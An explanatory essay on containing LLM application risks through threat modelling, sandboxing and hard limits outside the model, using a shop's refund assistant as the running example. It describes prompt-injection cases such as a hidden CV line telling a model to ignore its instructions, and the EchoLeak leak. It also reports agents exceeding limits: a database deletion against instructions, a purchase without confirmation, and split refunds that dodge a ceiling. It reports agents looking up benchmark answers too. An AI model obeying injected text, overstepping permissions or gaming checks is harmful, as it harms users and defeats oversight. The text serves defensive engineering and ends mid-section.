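# Can sandboxing and threat assessment contain the risks of LLM applications when model outputs are unpredictable?

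## What an LLM application is, and why its outputs cannot be predicted

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and then shows people the output or acts on it. Chatbots are the most familiar kind. Other applications sort mail, write and run code, or book travel, so the model's output can change files, move money or send messages.

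Security engineers were using threat models and sandboxes to deal with software that might cause harm long before LLMs existed. A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it, and what the system's builders do about it. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. People disagree about how far these practices protect an LLM application, largely because nobody can list in advance what the model will output.

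### From the next token to a refund

A shop might run a support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and issues refunds where the shop's policy allows.

The model at the centre of the assistant repeats one small operation. It takes the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

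p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that developers can often adjust. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy support agent with only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The model gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the probabilities then depend on the temperature:

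| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A piece of code called the decoder then picks one token. It may draw at random according to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, this agent would then deny the request in about two of every hundred runs. The decoder may instead always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that offers "temperature zero" usually switches to greedy decoding. With either method, the decoder appends the chosen token to the text and the model computes the next set of scores.

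The model only produces text. The software around it, often called the harness, carries out any action, such as issuing a refund. For each email, the harness combines the shop's instructions, the refund policy, the customer's message, any order records and a list of available tools into one long input. It sends this input to the model and checks whether the output has the form of a tool call, which is an output that the software carries out as an action. For example, a tool call might be a line that names the lookup tool and order A173. The harness then runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. When a model chooses its own next actions in this way over many steps, the application is an agent. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) credits many of the largest gains in reliability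 to memory, tool interfaces and control logic added around an unchanged model.

The harness also makes mistakes more serious. An odd token from a chatbot gives the reader an odd phrase, but in the support assistant a few different tokens can turn an order lookup into an escalation. The escalation returns a different result, which becomes part of the model's next input. Small differences can therefore grow as the model generates each token, and grow again with each action the application takes.

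The outcome is hard to predict for four reasons. First, the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Second, small changes in wording can change what the model does, and nobody has tried most possible inputs. Third, attackers can write text that steers the model. Fourth, an agent can reach its goal by a route its builders never thought of. The temperature setting affects only the variation between runs, and it does not fully remove that variation.

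### The same email, run twice

Outputs are expected to vary between runs with random sampling, but more surprisingly, they can also vary with greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after such differences.

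The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server that runs a model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The server's load changes from moment to moment, so the shop's email is processed in batches of different sizes and gets very slightly different scores.

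Those differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 (0.19%) changed, all where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. But each answer consists of many choices, and in their test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found the same pattern in a commercial service. Across thousands of queries to OpenAI's models with fixed random seeds, divergences were sparse and clustered at a small number of positions. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are affected most, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism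 in LLM Inference*, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

Engineers can fix this, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 completions came out identical. In a separate speed test, the same approach took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving system, built on that work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the mode's overhead at about 34%. A company that rents its model from a provider usually cannot make this choice. Its tests can also miss the variation, which may appear at some input lengths and not others. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty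 found one model whose scores did not vary with batch size when the input was 512 tokens long, but varied at more than half of all steps when it was 256.

A customer-service agent that completes a task today may fail at it tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of a set of airline-support tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds in a simulated database. They set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, which excluded the reasoning models. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, which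 is also a prompted LLM. Real customers vary in what they say too, and a real shop has other sources of variation, such as changing stock levels, payment timeouts and model updates by the provider.

### Emails nobody has tried

Suppose the shop makes serving fully deterministic and freezes everything else. The same input now always gives the same output, so the shop can replay an incident exactly. But it still does not know how the assistant will respond to inputs it has not tested. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens. They are counting outputs, but the same calculation applies to customers' messages. Although most of those sequences are gibberish, the sensible ones still outnumber any set of tests the shop could run.

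An LLM application often treats similar emails alike, but the exceptions are hard to guess, so testing a sample is not enough. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave open models questions together with a tool that computes the answer, and used greedy decoding throughout. One question asked how many heavy atoms a molecule has. Under four of five equivalent wordings, the model Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted atoms in prose, reached its output limit without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. The setup was repeatable, since two runs of 200 items, processed one at a time, gave identical answers, but a test using only the other four wordings would have missed this failure.

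Agents with looser instructions can vary more. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of self-directed agents in simulated public services, one model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, but in 0% under one rewording with the same meaning and 100% under another. With only ten runs per wording, the 60% is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%. The shop's own system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, also matters. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that changing the emphasis of system prompts from tool use to safety changed the rate of safe tool calls by 21 percentage points in the least affected of six models and by 57 in the most affected. Those prompts differed in meaning, so part of the shift is models following instructions. Even so, editing a system prompt can invalidate an earlier safety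 test.

However, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity to wording falls as the models in a series get larger. Rabanser and colleagues also found that typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing barely reduced most leading models' accuracy on the airline tasks, though the same changes caused marked drops for several of them on open-ended research questions. They attribute the difference to support tasks allowing only a few valid sequences of tool calls, which makes a slight misreading less likely to cause an error. The shop's assistant is therefore probably among the easier cases. But a small loss of average accuracy does not show how the assistant would handle the one strange email in a hundred thousand, which a busy shop will receive.

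### Text written to steer the model

Attackers deliberately look for the bad inputs that ordinary customers find by accident. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into what the model reads, and the model treats that text as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. In the shop, an attacker would put a similar line in an email to ask for a refund.

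The comparison in the title is with an older attack, in which a website carelessly pastes a visitor's input into a database command and so lets the visitor write commands of their own. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which tell the database engine which parts are data so that it never executes them. A model has no equivalent, because the shop's policy and the customer's email reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to give the shop's instructions priority, mark the email as data, or try to detect attacks. David C thinks these measures make attacks less likely to succeed but may never rule them out as parameterised queries did, and is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

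Testing the assistant on ordinary customer emails does not measure how often it will fail under attack. Even if it mishandles only one in ten thousand of those emails, attackers can choose what they write and keep trying until something works. They also don't have to write to the shop directly. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that arrive through the results of tool calls, tool descriptions, an agent's stored memory and messages from other agents.

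### Routes nobody planned

An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker or odd wording, by finding a way to its goal that its builders did not consider. Suppose the shop limits each refund to £50 and instructs the assistant to settle complaints. A customer wants £120 back, and the assistant issues three refunds of £40, each within the limit. Jing and colleagues note more generally that every call in a sequence can look harmless while the sequence is unsafe.

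Rabanser and colleagues describe three real cases. Agents have looked up a benchmark's answers online, which is plainly an unplanned route to a good score. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without getting the required user confirmation. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database, although its instructions had forbidden this. The Replit case is a weaker example of unforeseen behavior, because whoever wrote the instructions had foreseen the danger, even though they failed to prevent it.

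More capable models may not be more predictable. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. Having more ways to solve a task helps an agent work around a broken tool, but it also lets the agent work around a rule.

### How ordinary software differs

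A conventional refund program contains a line that compares the requested amount with what the customer paid. Anyone can read that line, and it applies to every request, even unforeseen ones. Conventional programs have bugs, and large ones often surprise their makers, but a programmer can usually trace a bug to a place in the code and remove it. A model has no line about refunds to inspect. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that security teams, which used to give definite advice, can give only statistical assurances about AI, with wide uncertainty.

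That is true of the model but less true of the application, most of which is still ordinary software. The refund tool can refuse any amount above the price paid, whatever the model outputs. It can also add up earlier refunds on the same order, which would have stopped the three payments of £40. David C recommends putting the effort into deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system does.

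### Risk, and two meanings of "contain"

Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it does. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues define it as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does. Invented figures show why both factors matter. If one email in a thousand leads to a wrong refund of £40, the expected loss is 4p per email. If one in a million leads to a leak of customer records that costs the shop £2 million, the expected loss is £2 per email, fifty times as much, and ordinary tests would not catch an event that rare. These averages can still mislead, because a shop that can absorb many wrong refunds may not survive one leak. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall reliability average.

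All four kinds of unpredictability make the likelihood hard to know. The damage is often easier to bound. The blast radius of a system is the most damage it could do if it behaved as badly as its access allows. Call it B, and let p be the unknown probability of a harmful event. Then

risk ≤ p × B ≤ B

and the outer bound holds whatever p turns out to be. If the payment service enforces a ceiling of £2,000 a day on the assistant's refunds, the shop cannot lose more than that through refunds in a day, and nobody had to forecast a single output to establish it. For prompt injection David C uses the same worst case: assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

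This bound is the main attraction of containment, but people use "contain" to mean either limiting which files, machines and internet addresses the software can reach, or limiting the harm that results. The two are nearly the same for an agent that rearranges a throwaway copy of some files with no network connection, but they differ for the support assistant. Even if the shop perfectly confines it to the mail server, the order database and the payment service, the assistant can still use those systems, which it needs for its job, to refund the wrong person, turn away a customer with a valid claim, or send one customer's address to another.

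## The case for threat modelling, and the assumptions it makes

A shop can build a threat model to find out in advance how its support assistant could refund the wrong person. Many teams do this with the Four Question Framework, which the security consultant Adam Shostack applies to LLMs in *PHANTOM-B* (2026). The team asks, in order, what it is building, how that could fail or cause harm, which measures to take in response, and whether the whole exercise was thorough enough. The method starts from the system's parts and connections, which the shop knows even though it cannot predict what the model will output.

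### The support assistant as a diagram

To answer the first question, the team draws a data-flow diagram, which shows external entities, processes, data stores, and the data flows between them (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025, *ThreMoLIA*). In the shop's diagram, the customer, the model provider and the payment service are external entities, the harness is a process, and the order database and the activity log are data stores. The customer's email flows to the harness, which sends the model one long input, gets text back, and then queries the database, orders a refund or sends a reply.

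The team then marks trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parts of the system that do not fully trust each other. One runs between the customer and the harness, because anybody can send an email. Others separate the harness from the model provider, the payment service and the database. The placement of these lines matters because, as Nagaraja and Bahsi explain in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), analysts generally trust the components inside a boundary and don't analyse them directly, but suspect every flow that crosses one.

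To answer the second question, the team goes through the diagram with a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which is named after six kinds of threat. Software teams have used it for more than 25 years.

| STRIDE category | An example in the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A fraudster writes from an address that resembles a customer's |
| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | A line in an email changes how the model applies the refund policy |
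| Repudiation: denying an action when no record can settle it | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the log does not show which email led to it |
| Information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Someone sends thousands of very long emails, and real customers wait for days |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | A customer gets a refund that only a manager may approve |

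The team rates each threat by likelihood and impact, then chooses measures for the worst ones. Ordinary code could restrict the lookup tool to orders belonging to the sender's verified account, restrict refunds to the card the customer originally used, and link each tool call in the log to the email that came before it.

Nagaraja and Bahsi carried out the exercise for a health assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. Their diagram has five external entities, 33 data flows, seven processes, four data stores and eight trust boundaries. They drew the model as a process, for which STRIDE's usual rules point to spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Drawing it as a data store would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege. They also assumed that the model runs on the health provider's own machines. If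 it were rented, they write, they would have drawn it as an external entity and looked mainly for spoofing and repudiation. The support shop rents its model, so a team that applied this rule mechanically would check the least predictable part of the system for only those two threats. The team might still catch tampering on the data flows to and from the model's provider if it checked those flows separately.

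### What the lists for LLMs add

STRIDE works best for harm that somebody intends. If the model invents a returns policy and a customer relies on it, nobody has spoofed or tampered with anything. Shostack wrote PHANTOM-B for teams that call a model, whether they rent it or run it themselves. The name stands for eight threats:

- prompt injection;
- hallucination, such as the invented policy;
- anthropomorphization, for example expecting "do not refund twice" to work on a model as it would on a clerk;
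- non-explainability, when the shop cannot say why it refused a claim;
- training issues, including data that someone has poisoned on purpose;
- over-reliance on the model;
- missing security engineering, a catch-all for ordinary precautions that a team skipped;
- biases.

At least half of these eight threats need no attacker. Shostack keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole and uses PHANTOM-B only for the parts around the model. He describes the eight as "prompts, rather than categories". They are meant to make a team think of specific threats, so it does not matter if a threat fits under two headings or none. The framework contains no defences, because Shostack thinks those change faster than the threats.

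OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of web vulnerabilities, publishes two lists for AI. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for agentic applications in December 2025. The list for LLM applications came out in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

| Rank | LLM applications (August 2026) | Agentic applications (December 2025) |
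|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency: more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain: flawed models, data or packages from others | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
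| 6 | Unbounded consumption: runaway use of computing | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure: leaks of system prompts, tool definitions and the like | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the index an application searches for documents | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling: passing output unchecked to other software | Rogue agents |

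The first list treats the model as a component in an application, while the second treats it as an actor with tools and memory. A support assistant that issues refunds needs both lists. The evidence behind the agentic list is uneven. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries. Their example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. They name no incident for cascading failures or for insecure communication between agents.

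Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP, for the first time, checked its experts' opinions against incident records for the LLM list. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The expert and incident rankings differed sharply on two risks. Experts voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data, although experts had put it near the bottom.

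OWASP explains the first gap by saying that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because attackers may seldom try prompt injection, or vulnerability databases may rarely record it. A shop whose assistant gave away a refund has little reason to file a report. The misinformation result is easier to use. A shop whose threat model covers only attackers will probably miss one of the most common ways its assistant can go wrong.

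MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much more detailed catalogue called ATLAS. It sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways to achieve them), and adds case studies and mitigations. Since September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique, so that a team can tell an attack that has worked in a laboratory from one with stronger evidence behind it. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, it mapped attack patterns to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that many attacks rely on. Blocking one of these can stop several kinds of attack. MITRE has also begun to write code that simulates the catalogued attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots,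 so that teams can test their defences.

Shostack rates ATLAS as high effort to learn and use, and his own tool, PHANTOM-B, as low effort for both. He may be biased, but his rating of ATLAS is plausible because few small companies will work through its catalogue of well over a hundred techniques.

### A component that may output anything

None of these lists predicts what a model will output. The best argument for threat modelling is that it doesn't require such a prediction, because a team can assume that the model may output anything and work out what would follow.

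Suppose the harness accepts four tool calls: look up an order, issue a refund, send a reply, and escalate to a person. The model's outputs can then have only four kinds of effect, however many outputs are possible. For each tool, the team imagines the worst call the model could make. For refunds, that is repeatedly refunding the wrong order for the largest amount. If the tool checks the sender, the card and the total refunded, the worst it can do is refund customers what they paid, up to the daily ceiling.

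OWASP's advice follows the same reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, in its 2026 list, advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, also recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled".

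The argument weakens as a tool's inputs become less constrained. A refund has an order number and an amount, and code can check both. A reply is free text, so the harness can fix the recipient, strip out links and search for other customers' addresses, but it can't reliably check whether the reply describes the returns policy correctly. Inputs are even less constrained when a tool runs any command the model writes. A team can do little about the command itself, so it has to limit the environment where the command runs.

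Nagaraja and Bahsi show how easily a team can lose the benefit of this assumption. They treat data exchanged with the model as untrusted when they draw their boundaries, but they leave over-reliance out of scope because they "assume the LLM outputs to be trustworthy". That may be a reasonable way to keep a study of cyberattacks manageable. But a patient who follows wrong advice about a medicine can be harmed without an attacker crossing any boundary, and a hospital that copied the study's scope would miss that threat.

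### Can anyone list the threats?

Critics can object that a threat model is a list of ways to cause harm, and that no such list is ever complete. The lists for LLMs support this objection. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared OWASP's earlier top ten with ATLAS and found no direct ATLAS equivalent for three entries: insecure output handling, excessive agency and over-reliance. ATLAS has also grown quickly. Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques in April 2025. By September MITRE listed 66, plus 46 sub-techniques, and EC-Council, a security training body, more recently gave a total of 170, which probably includes sub-techniques. Some of the growth must reflect new kinds of product, but a team that worked through every entry in April 2025 would still have missed much of what ATLAS now contains.

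Research on attacks also has gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of an agent's attack surface they address. It finds that few papers have studied one zone of that surface, and that defences cluster where the attack research does. One person did the sorting, but the finding held up in four checks that varied the analysis. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) compares the known attack surface with the attacks researchers have tested and backed with public code or data. It cautions that a study covering several attacks and several designs may not have tested every combination. Those combinations may well matter most for an assistant connected to mail, orders and payments.

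A direct test of how much a single team misses would give several teams the same application and compare what each one found. Jedrzejewski and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers had no agreed benchmark for a threat model and no established metrics for its quality, and that nobody had validated the methods for LLM applications in industry. Threat models can also differ without anyone having made a mistake. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to several ways of deploying a model and shows that design choices change which threats apply.

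Automating threat modelling may not help much yet. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want an LLM to draft the threat model, and they include a quality check because its drafts will vary. Shostack recalls a student on a training course who called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter.

Defenders of threat modelling can reply that a team does not need to list every route, because a limit such as the refund ceiling holds whatever the cause. The team does have to list everything the assistant can reach, which means its tools, its credentials and the data stores it can write to. That list is far shorter, and the shop can check it against its own configuration.

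This seems right for a support assistant with four fixed tools, but less convincing for agents whose access changes while they run. The supply-chain entry on the agentic list concerns agents that load third-party tools and instructions as they work. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, also describes a programming assistant leaking a powerful access token to another agent with fewer rights, which an attacker can then use to make private code public. A diagram that showed only the second agent's intended permissions would understate what it could do.

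### When an email becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is hard to analyse with trust boundaries, because an email can start to act as an instruction after crossing one. Nagaraja and Bahsi accordingly found prompt injection in two places in their diagram, once in the flow from the user to the web application and again inside the model. They suggest filters for the first and further training for the second. Shostack, who calls the problem "currently unsolvable", would not expect either to be enough. In his example, an employee using an expenses system adds a fond story about a grandmother who always approved such claims, and the model approves an expensive hotel stay.

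The team can still use trust boundaries if it moves them, treating everything the model outputs after reading a customer's email as though the customer had written it. The refund tool then checks a call to refund £500 on order A173 in the same way as it would check a customer's request for £500 through a form on the website, so the team no longer has to decide whether the model was fooled.

Under this approach, the assistant loses its discretion. Suppose the shop wants it to offer unhappy customers £20 as a goodwill gesture. If the model's output carries only the customer's authority, the tool must refuse, because no customer is entitled to the money. If the tool allows the payment, then in effect any customer who can persuade the assistant is entitled to £20. A shop may accept that, and the threat model at least shows what it is accepting.

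Untrusted text can also spread through storage. Invicti points out that an injection which reaches an agent's persistent memory affects every later session that reads it. If the support assistant saves a note that returns are free for everyone, and reads it back when answering other people, its notes also belong on the customer's side of the boundary. A data-flow diagram can represent this, but it will be wrong for an LLM application if the team draws the boundary once, around the mail server, and trusts everything behind it.

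### One rating, two orders

Once a team has listed the threats, it usually ranks them, which requires a likelihood for each. In a widely used method published by OWASP, the assessor scores eight likelihood factors and eight impact factors from 0 to 9, then averages each set. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or above is high. A grid then combines the two levels into an overall severity.

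Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes*, applied the method to an imaginary university assistant, an open model that the university has fine-tuned on its course and administrative data. They compared two threats, prompt injection by a student and training data poisoned by an outsider. The first two columns of figures below show their likelihood scores. The last two show the scores with three of the guesses changed.

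| Likelihood factor | Injection, original | Poisoning, original | Injection, rescored | Poisoning, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Motive | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 0 | 7 | **7** |
| Size of the group | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Ease of exploit | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Awareness | 9 | 1 | 9 | **9** |
| Chance of escaping detection | 8 | 8 | **1** | 8 |
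| Average | 6.75 (high) | 4.25 (medium) | 5.875 (medium) | 6.125 (high) |

The impact scores for injection (4.5) and poisoning (5.5) are both medium, so likelihood determines which risk ranks higher. In the original scoring, injection is a high risk and poisoning a medium one, and Pankajakshan and colleagues conclude that a practitioner could deal with injection first. The rescoring ranks poisoning above injection.

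Each change is debatable but plausible. An opportunity score of 0 means that attackers need full access or expensive resources, but in the scenario someone uploads a poisoned dataset to a public website, which seems closer to "some access or resources", a 7. The written analysis calls the weakness "hidden", which OWASP scores as 4 for awareness, but the scoring table uses 1, for "unknown". Researchers have since published the finding, which Shostack cites, that roughly 250 documents are enough to poison models across a wide range of sizes, so "public knowledge", a 9, is defensible today. The change to the injection column is the most generous. An optimistic assessor might count the university assistant's filter as active detection because it compares inputs with past attacks, but it misses variations.

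An assessor could get different severities from the same scores. OWASP advises teams with good information about business impact to use business impact alone, but Pankajakshan and colleagues average it with technical impact. If they had followed the business impact scores alone, they would have rated injection as critical and poisoning as high.

OWASP warns that the estimates are quite uncertain, and its page opens by directing readers to more mature methods. This problem predates LLMs. In 2016, ISACA's *Application Security Risk* asked how likely a breach at the retailer Home Depot had been before it happened, given that the company had no history of breaches, and argued for a risk measure that excludes the probability of attack. With LLMs, failures that involve no attacker have become important. The OWASP form includes questions about attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and numbers, which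 can't be sensibly answered for a returns policy that the model made up.

One reply is to rank threats by impact and assume that each one will happen. Pankajakshan and colleagues partly take this approach. They hold impact constant when a defence improves, because an attacker who gets through does the same damage as before. Ranking by impact is enough to justify measures that take little work, such as a refund ceiling, which the shop should add however likely the threat is.

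Expensive measures are harder to assess. OWASP gives the example of spending $100,000 on controls that prevent $2,000 of fraud a year, which would take 50 years to pay for itself. That calculation requires knowing how often the fraud occurs. To decide whether to pay someone to read every reply before it goes out, the shop needs at least a rough rate of bad replies. It can estimate that rate for ordinary emails by testing a sample. It has no comparable way to estimate how many attackers there will be next year, so for attacks it would do better to compare the cost of a measure with the largest loss it would prevent.

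### Last year's threat model

The poisoning score also shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated. Pankajakshan and colleagues published theirs in March 2024, and the result about 250 documents appeared in October 2025. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of OWASP's rankings, excessive agency rose from sixth to third, unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. Shostack writes that the design patterns of 2026 deeply influenced PHANTOM-B, so it may need revising soon.

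The usual answer is to keep revising the threat model. The shop should review its diagram whenever it adds a tool or a data source, or when the model version changes. This takes discipline, particularly when the provider updates the model and the shop's own code hasn't changed.

Assuming that the model may output anything also makes a threat model last longer. If the refund tool is safe against every possible call, a new model cannot invent a call that makes it unsafe. But that safety depends on the tool's code having no exploitable bugs and, for an agent that runs commands, on the sandbox having none. These are claims about how skilled an attacker would have to be. OWASP scores skill from 1, for none, to 9, for the ability to penetrate secure systems. A model that deserved a low score when the team did its assessment may deserve a 9 after two upgrades, even though the diagram has not changed.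 The team should therefore record assumptions such as "the model cannot find a new flaw in the container", with the date and model version, so that whoever installs the next upgrade knows what to test again.

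## The case for a boundary outside the model

A refund ceiling and a container both sit outside the model, and both work the same way whatever it outputs. Many engineers think every LLM application should rest on measures like these. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's output does harm only when something carries it out.
2. Builders can make every such action pass a checkpoint.
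3. The checkpoint is fixed code, which no prompt can persuade.
4. So the damage has a limit, whatever the model outputs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a detailed version of this view in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Its engineers write that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing because people give agents more access. A year earlier, they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, so they put most of their effort into limiting the possible damage. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) and the chipmaker NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, hold similar views.

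In the support assistant, a line of text that names the refund tool and order A173 does nothing until the harness runs it. The premise about harm is less clear for a reply. The mail server delivers the reply, but the customer decides whether to act on it, and no software controls whether the customer believes it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* leaves inaccurate or manipulated output out of its scope and treats it as the user's responsibility. That is reasonable for a programmer who reviews an agent's code, but harder to defend for a customer who asks about returns.

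The premise about persuasion is sound. An attacker's wording may sway a model, or a second model that supervises it, but it cannot change how a line of code compares a sum with £2,000. The code may still contain a bug that an attacker could exploit without persuading either model.

The most doubtful premise is that every action can pass through a checkpoint. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that sandboxing works only if it covers all the relevant effects. The shop's builders would have to know every way an output can take effect. For each one, they would need a rule that separates harm from ordinary work and is simple enough to write as code. They have such a rule for refunds, but not for the wording of a reply.

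Where the premises hold, one boundary protects against several causes of harm. Anthropic divides the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks from outside. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot be stolen from there in any of these cases.

### What a cap does to the expected loss

The payment service's ceiling of £2,000 a day also limits the shop's expected daily loss through refunds to £2,000, however likely a bad output is. A comparison with a model-layer defence shows when the ceiling helps. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injections, attackers succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapt to its responses. Suppose fraudsters each try to get a £50 refund from the shop, and 0.1% of their attempts succeed.

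| Attempts in a day | Expected loss without a ceiling | Expected loss with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £50 | at most £50 |
| 10,000 | £500 | at most £500 |
| 100,000 | £5,000 | at most £2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | £50,000 | at most £2,000 |

When fraudsters make only a few attempts, the model's resistance keeps the shop's losses small, and the ceiling hardly matters. But the fraudsters choose how many attempts to make, and after enough attempts only the ceiling limits what they get.

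The ceiling limits the loss per day, so the total depends on how soon somebody notices. A fraud can cost up to £14,000 if the shop checks its refunds against its orders every Friday, and up to £730,000 if nobody checks for a year. The ceiling must also be higher than the genuine refunds on a busy day, which might reach £1,500 after Christmas. An attacker who uses up the ceiling leaves real customers waiting for their money.

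A refund ceiling also limits only the losses from refunds. The blast radius of the whole assistant is at most the sum of the worst losses through each thing it can reach. If it can read every customer's record, and a leak of those records would cost £2 million, the bound for a day is £2,002,000, and lowering the refund ceiling barely changes it. Changing the lookup tool to return only the orders of the customer who wrote in would reduce the bound far more. Some harms, such as an insulting reply, have no obvious monetary value, so they can't be included in the sum until someone estimates one.

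### The reference monitor

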